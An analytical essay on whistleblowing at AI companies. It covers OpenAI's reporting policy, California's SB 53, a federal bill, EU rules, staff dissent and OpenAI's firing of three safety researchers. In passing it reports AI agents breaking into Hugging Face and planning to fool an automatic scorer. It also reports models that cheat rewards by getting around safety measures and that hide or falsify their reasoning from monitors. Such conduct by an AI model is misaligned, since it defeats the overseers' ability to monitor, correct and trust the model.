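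OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. AIWI counts these timelines among the main improvements, but the policy applies them only to misconduct reports. It gives no deadline for handling safety concerns, and describes that process as a way to find out whether the right decision-makers have enough information, rather than as a formal investigation.

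That check would have been useful before Challenger's launch, when senior officials hadn't heard about the engineers' objections. It is much less useful when executives have heard a concern and rejected it, as they reportedly did with the warning about monitoring.

The two categories also overlap. OpenAI lists failure to follow its *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern, but SB 53 can make ignoring a published framework illegal, which would also make it misconduct. The same report could therefore lead to a formal investigation or an informal review, depending on how Compliance classifies it.

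AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders beforehand, though the company said it was already revising the policy. The policy omits some duties under SB 53, including monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may well perform these duties anyway, but an employee reading the policy wouldn't know to expect them. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, because American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

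### What other developers publish

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the scaling policy. An employee worried about a danger that the scaling policy doesn't address may therefore have no anonymous channel designed for it. Whenever Anthropic removes a commitment from the scaling policy, as it did in February 2026, it also narrows what staff can report through the anonymous channel.

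Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain. Outsiders can't check that answer if a company hasn't published its policy. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which doesn't name the company.

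AIWI found that none of the companies it compared publishes data on how its reporting channels perform. Even OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people have used its Integrity Line, how many reports reached the board, or whether any led to a changed decision.

### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal law has long protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Private-sector employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that these laws leave out many of the most serious AI risks. It is usually legal to release a model that some of its engineers think is dangerous,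 so an engineer who reports the danger may have no protection. Koch runs AIWI and campaigns for stronger laws, but AI companies have rarely claimed that existing laws cover such cases.

Reporting internally first, as companies prefer, can expose employees to retaliation. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, an important financial law, doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report only within the company. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this figure doesn't show that doing so is more dangerous than going outside, but it does show that employees can't assume reporting internally is safe.

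| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | All employees for illegal acts; some safety staff for catastrophic risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others |
| What they may report | Illegal acts; catastrophic risks | Breaches of federal law; failures to respond to serious dangers; security flaws | Breaches of the EU laws it covers |
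| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | The company and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill | In force |

### SB 53's protections

SB 53 is strongest when an employee thinks the company has broken SB 53. Any employee may tell the attorney general that a large developer isn't following its safety framework or has made a materially misleading statement about its risks. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an employee with reasonable cause to think that OpenAI had misled the public could have taken OpenAI's evidence on the model's autonomy to the attorney general.

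The law gives much weaker protection to people who report dangers that are legal. It protects them only if they are "covered employees", whom FindLaw's copy of the statute defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security or only a small team that handles catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Contractors don't qualify, though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

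The danger must also meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Even an employee who had foreseen the exact attack in Tumbler Ridge couldn't have reported it as one, because it killed or injured 35 people and the law requires more than 50. The definition also leaves out cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that people died from atomic tests in Nevada, which were also lawful federal activity.

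An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong position in court. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can temporarily block the dismissal and must consider whether it would frighten other staff into silence. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must also pass reports from its anonymous channel to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This is a good safeguard against executives who would prefer the board not to know, but a quarterly report may come too late if a release is imminent.

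The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold brings in every 11 minutes or less. A lawsuit by the employee would deter a company more, though she would have to bring it while out of work.

Whoever receives a report must also be able to understand it. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law. The engineer could therefore be fully protected when reporting a lawful danger, but the official who receives the report couldn't do anything about it.

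### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republican and three Democratic senators. It would protect anyone who reports a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. A company could argue that it had responded appropriately, but the employee would need only a reasonable belief that it hadn't.

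Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She couldn't sign these rights away, even in an exit agreement, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

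The Senate sent the bill to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, but the protections hadn't become law by then. If Congress doesn't pass the original bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

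The bill doesn't protect people who go to the press. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes protecting them when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

### The European rules

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, as OpenAI summarises it for its European staff, an employee may go public if she has reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence.

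The directive protects reports of illegal conduct. This may include ignoring a serious risk, because the AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce such risks from their most capable models. The directive may therefore avoid the old gap in American protections. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets insiders report suspected breaches of the Act, anonymously if they wish. The directive has expressly covered reports of such breaches since 2 August 2026.

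Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. An engineer there can report concerns to the EU's AI Office, but European employment law will probably do little to protect her if she loses her job as a result.

### What happened to people who spoke up

AIWI has published 22 cases selected from more than 70. Six involve named people: Kokotajlo and the other letter-writers, Haugen, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. In most of these six cases, the people first raised their concerns internally and went outside the company when that failed. AIWI reports that every case had some impact on the company.

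The last finding is weaker than it sounds. AIWI counts public scrutiny as impact, and a case that attracted none would be unlikely to become well known. Six people are also too few to support percentages. AIWI says Kokotajlo's case significantly influenced SB 53, but in a summary elsewhere it describes the direct link to policy as unknown.

The personal outcomes for the six vary. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. An employee thinking of speaking up might learn more from his case than from the others, because it shows that someone can win legally and still lose his career.

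The other 16 cases come from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. If true, this is the kind of fact that a reader of a system card most needs and can't find out. Six of the cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Those companies may behave worse, or their staff may talk to reporters more. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side.

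### Keeping secrets and hearing warnings

OpenAI (2026) defends its confidentiality agreements by distinguishing concerns from trade secrets and by citing its technology's importance to national security. This defense has considerable merit. An employee who published the prompts that defeat a weapons filter, in order to prove that it fails, would make the danger worse. Leaks can also make colleagues less frank. Safety staff who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper may stop writing them, which would leave later investigators with fewer records.

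These are good reasons to limit what employees give to journalists, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosure to the press. The same reasons are much weaker for limiting reports to a regulator, who can read a secret without publishing it. Yet according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against legislation that included protections for whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out. The companies would have a stronger argument about security, since LawAI notes that California doesn't require its official channels to keep reports confidential, but the state could add that requirement without protecting fewer people.

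To serve both aims, a channel would have to reach an outside body that can lawfully read confidential material, has the expertise to judge it and can make the company respond. AIWI's Third Opinion service partly meets this need by letting insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. But those experts can't see the company's evidence or order the company to act.

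The employee would also need to know in advance which documents she may take. A workable rule might let her give the outside body any document reasonably necessary to show the danger, and forbid her to give it to anyone else. If the body missed a deadline, or the danger was imminent, the law could protect a public warning that left out technical details. For example, she could say, "The company released this model after its safeguards failed an internal test," which would give people the information they need without helping an attacker much.

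Developers could also publish yearly figures on how many concerns staff raised through each channel, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. Small companies might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone. The figures would reveal no trade secrets, and they would help outsiders interpret a lack of reports. If a developer with thousands of employees had a year of serious incidents and received no reports, its staff probably didn't trust the channels.

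## Disputes between AI companies and their safety staff

When an AI company's employees speak publicly, outsiders have to decide how much to believe them. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter wrote that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. But a sincere employee can still be mistaken, or can be right about a danger but wrong about the company's motives. A company that fires a critic may have had a separate, good reason.

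### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's managers asked her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names, and she replied with conditions for staying. That December, Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Google had complained that the paper ignored relevant research, and readers could judge that complaint for themselves once the paper was published in 2021.

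In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI could answer Leike's broad complaint with equally broad assurances, but its records could confirm or refute the more specific claim that it had tested GPT-4o's safety in about a week.

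According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI also moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team on catastrophic risks, to other work that July without a public announcement, days before senators wrote to Sam Altman about "emerging safety concerns". Outsiders can't infer much from such a move, because a company might reassign a manager either to sideline him or because it needs him elsewhere.

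### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Huo describes it as a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The full headline of Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes it more narrowly, as a call for the ability to slow down. OpenAI's response was closer to the narrower description. The company said the world might need to pace AI's progress "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to help develop ways to do so.

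The letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Their participation is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI reaches the top of the industry. It also made signing safer for everyone else, so outsiders can infer less about a person's courage or conviction from a signature than from a lone protest. The letter is not evidence that any particular company broke a promise or released an unsafe model.

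Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

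Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Curi (2026) later wrote in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that "several" colleagues had endorsed his concerns. Anthropic's leaders soon conceded part of his argument, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop safeguards, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, quoted an essay by Amodei on the subject and added that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

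By the end of September, Coxon and Anthropic's management mostly agreed that the pace was dangerous, but they still disagreed about whether Anthropic was acting as if it believed this. A post on X can't resolve that disagreement.

### What insiders told Axios in November

On 24 November Mills reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

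The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

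Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

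Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show how common a view is. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them. If only 1% thought the strongest models were too dangerous to release, that would be 100 people, more than enough to supply every source. If half did, a reporter might well end up with the same number of sources. Some of the sources didn't work at either company, and alarmed people probably have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

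The technical claims are better supported because named people have backed some of them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly in September that models were getting better at working out when someone was watching them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had found agents planning to fool an automatic scorer. The claim about executives' motives has no comparable support, and it concerns a choice they may not have made yet.

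Both companies' replies are more useful than a flat denial, since each mentions something that outsiders could in principle verify. Anthropic could say which training run it delayed and for how long. OpenAI could publish each occasion on which its new requirements delayed a release. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said that the company wouldn't speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control. He made that promise to investors as well as the public, which may make it riskier to break. However, he left the company to judge how much confidence is enough.

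### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and on its commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team who, according to the researchers, had coined the term "pacing". All three had wanted the workings of AI systems to stay visible and open to outsiders, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

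The dispute seems to have begun with a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI set out to find the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, summarising an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

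OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the break-in alongside METR. Constantin writes that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him, though Free Press Journal says only that "some of them" had been messaging him. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about secrecy, including the arrest a few weeks earlier of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

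On the day it fired the three researchers, OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It hasn't publicly described what any of the three did.

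*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's account of his dismissal. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

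Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. He called the official reason a pretext and believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed that access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't complete her request.

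On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied sharing concerns with The Information about whether people could monitor Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

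An unnamed research leader at OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and doesn't fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the firings.

### What evidence would decide the matter

OpenAI and the three employees it fired agree on more than their statements suggest. Both sides accept that the firings followed an investigation and that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and both say they want outside evaluators and models that people can monitor. They disagree about what the three did with information and why the company fired them.

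| Disputed point | OpenAI | The researchers | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | Yes, repeatedly | No, and they never gave confidential information to outsiders | Any surviving messages, and the written rules at the time |
| Did Korbak break the rules with METR? | It hasn't said so publicly | Talking to METR was his job | His instructions, and METR's copies of what he sent |
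| Did Wang misuse an executive's inbox? | It has given no public details | She had access for work and tried to give it up | Her request to IT, and the inbox's access logs |
| Was their safety work the real reason? | No | Yes | How OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules |

Each account is incomplete. Wang explains why she still had access to the inbox, but her reported explanation doesn't settle whether she used it after she stopped needing it. According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. That suggests good faith, but it leaves open whether OpenAI had let him decide what was sensitive. Korbak's job explains why he talked to METR but not which channels he used or what he passed on.

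OpenAI's account has gaps too. It told Huo that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that some of it involved that work. But Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't link the firings to communication with METR. If Korbak is right about what the company told him, its private explanation differs from its public one.

Both sides' central claims could also be largely true. An employee who discusses work with an outsider on a personal phone could break a rule without revealing any trade secrets. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets staff go to regulators but doesn't give them similar freedom to talk to outside researchers. The company might therefore describe a conversation as mishandling information when the researchers regard it as ordinary scientific discussion.

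In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz stresses in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the firing came from Aschenbrenner himself. The two cases might mean that OpenAI uses leaks as a pretext for removing critics, or equally that its secrecy rules conflict with the habits of safety researchers, many of whom expect to show drafts to colleagues elsewhere.

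The disappearing messages do little to show whether the researchers leaked anything. A leaker would use them to hide evidence, but many people use them simply for privacy. The deleted messages may also have been the best evidence that the researchers did nothing wrong.

A comparison with other employees would probably be the most informative evidence. Suppose 100 people at OpenAI had broken the same rule in the same way, and 20 of them worked closely with outside safety groups. If OpenAI had picked three of the 100 to fire without regard to their work, the chance that all three came from those 20 would be about 0.7%. If all three did come from that group, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the work influenced the firings. But if only people who dealt with outside groups broke the rule, outsiders could infer nothing about motive from the same three firings. It would also help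 to know whether the leak inquiry covered everyone who knew about Astra's design, or mainly people whom managers already found troublesome.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish this material, such as privacy, trade secrets or the risk of a lawsuit. It could still show the evidence to an outside lawyer whom both sides accept and let that lawyer publish a short conclusion. If either side refused this offer, readers would learn much more from the refusal than from anything either side has posted so far.

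On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman for some of the same facts in a letter about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. The questions were useful, but the signatories had partly prejudged whether the three were whistleblowers, and as members of the minority party they couldn't compel a reply.

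METR is part of OpenAI's November pilots, so the researchers' worst fear about METR hasn't come true. Their fear of narrower access has more support, because Apollo Research said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot.

Whatever the truth about the firings, they have made the silence of OpenAI's remaining staff less reassuring. An employee who reads only that three colleagues broke "clear policies" can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so a cautious employee will have none. OpenAI could partly fix this, without discussing the individuals, by telling staff exactly which kinds of contact are allowed.

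### How to weigh dissent

Outsiders can judge a dissenter's claim much as they would a developer's, by asking how likely the dissenter would be to make it if it were false.

Direct knowledge matters most in judging a staff member's claims. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the shuttle's damaged seals himself, so he knew more about them than the managers who overruled him. Ed Pierson had seen the disorder in Boeing's factory but knew nothing about the software that brought down the two aircraft. An AI researcher may likewise be an authority on one model's tests but know little more than the public about the board's deliberations.

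A specific claim deserves more weight than a general one because its author is more likely to be caught if it is false. The claim that a company tested a model for one week can be checked against dates, unlike the claim that the company doesn't care about safety. However, confidentiality rules can force even a well-informed person to be vague, as they may have done to the Right to Warn signatories.

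When several employees raise the same safety concern, their agreement adds much evidence only if they learned of the problem separately, just as a second audit adds much only if it is independent of the first. If ten colleagues are all relying on the same memo, their agreement is closer to one person's account than to ten separate ones.

A person who gives up a job to issue a warning almost certainly believes it but may still be wrong, and people often mistake this evidence of sincerity for evidence of truth. Some researchers also give up less than it seems. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and such people could presumably find another job within a week.

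The company's answer deserves as much attention as the complaint. A good answer addresses the actual allegation and gives facts that others can check. It is a bad sign if the company denies something nobody alleged or attacks the critic's character instead of replying, though a company that has caught an employee leaking can hardly avoid criticising that employee.

### Applying the criteria to Coxon and the fired researchers

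Coxon had direct knowledge of the culture at both companies, which makes his account of it valuable. Like everyone else, he had no special knowledge of whether future systems would escape human control. Hardly any of his public claims were specific. The claim that some AI developers fear for human survival within a few years is easy to check and plainly true, but it describes their beliefs, which may be wrong.

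Coxon had support from colleagues who still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose. They weren't fully independent of him, since they had worked in the same place and had probably heard the same arguments. His own sacrifice is hard to measure. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's record stock market debut and may have lost unvested shares, but he also gained a larger audience than most politicians reach. Some sceptics think that warnings about AI's power serve as advertising for it. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and saying that a company is gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to promote it.

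Anthropic, responding mostly through Amodei's essay, accepted that the pace was a problem but did not accept that the company had been irresponsible. Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence that experienced insiders are seriously worried, but weak evidence of any particular failure at Anthropic. The company's admission about the contractors' missing weapons filters is more informative about whether its safeguards work.

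The fired researchers have given more specific accounts than OpenAI has. Korbak, Balesni and Wang each described a particular conversation, and OpenAI knows whether those descriptions are accurate. It could have denied Korbak's account, but in its reported statements it has only repeated its general position. This is modest evidence that OpenAI told him what he says it did.

The fired employees know firsthand only what the company told them and what they did themselves. They didn't attend the meetings where managers decided to fire them, so their claim about the motive is an inference. Their accounts are also less independent than those of three separate critics would be, because they wrote their letter together and share an interest in clearing their names. They risked less by speaking than a current employee would, because they had already lost their jobs, though they may have made themselves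 harder to hire.

OpenAI responded well to the recommendations, which it accepted, but explained the firings poorly, giving only general terms. It seems reasonable to believe the researchers' account of the reasons OpenAI gave them, and to suspend judgement about whether they broke the rules and whether those rules were the real reason for the firings.

### When dissenters are wrong

Some of the dissenters must be mistaken, because they contradict each other. Some insiders told Mills that the control problem is fixable, while others want to end all training. Either the first group is dangerously complacent or the second is probably asking for too much. Outsiders who treat the staff as a single expert witness will miss this disagreement.

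An employee's public complaint about a fault can also be accurate but misleading if the employee doesn't know that someone else has dealt with it. For example, a tester who finds a way past a model's filters may never hear that another team has added a second layer of protection. Confidentiality inside companies makes this more likely, since people on different teams often can't see each other's work.

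Open disagreement may be a good sign. "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing," a spokesperson told Curi. The claim is convenient for the company, but it is largely correct. Researchers will argue about difficult technical questions, and if a company's employees never contradict it in public, either they are unusually agreeable or the company has made them afraid to speak. A company should not be ranked below its rivals merely because its employees feel free to complain. If Anthropic takes no action against the colleagues who backed Coxon, outsiders should count that in its favour.

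OpenAI's firings cast some doubt on its claim to welcome debate, but they don't disprove it, because a company can tolerate loud criticism on X and still punish people who share its secrets. It may also tolerate criticism of its politics more easily than criticism that might delay a product.

### How staff have changed company policy

Staff pressure has also had practical effects, some probably larger than those of the open letters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with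 the Pentagon.

It is hard to know how much credit the staff deserve. OpenAI says that its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash, and now regard some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. An executive who expected a law to pass would have had good reason to support it even if no employee had complained.

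Some officials in Washington dislike the result and see the companies as inconsistent, sometimes opposing rules and sometimes supporting them. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The complaint has some merit, because the public didn't elect these researchers either, and many of them own shares in the companies they criticise. A White House official nevertheless called OpenAI an incredible partner.

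Staff can in one respect hold a company to account better than most outsiders can, because they can ask questions, understand the answers, and harm the company by leaving. But this power belongs mainly to the few researchers whom a company can't easily replace. A junior tester or a contractor is at least as likely to see a safeguard fail, and managers have much less reason to fear losing them.
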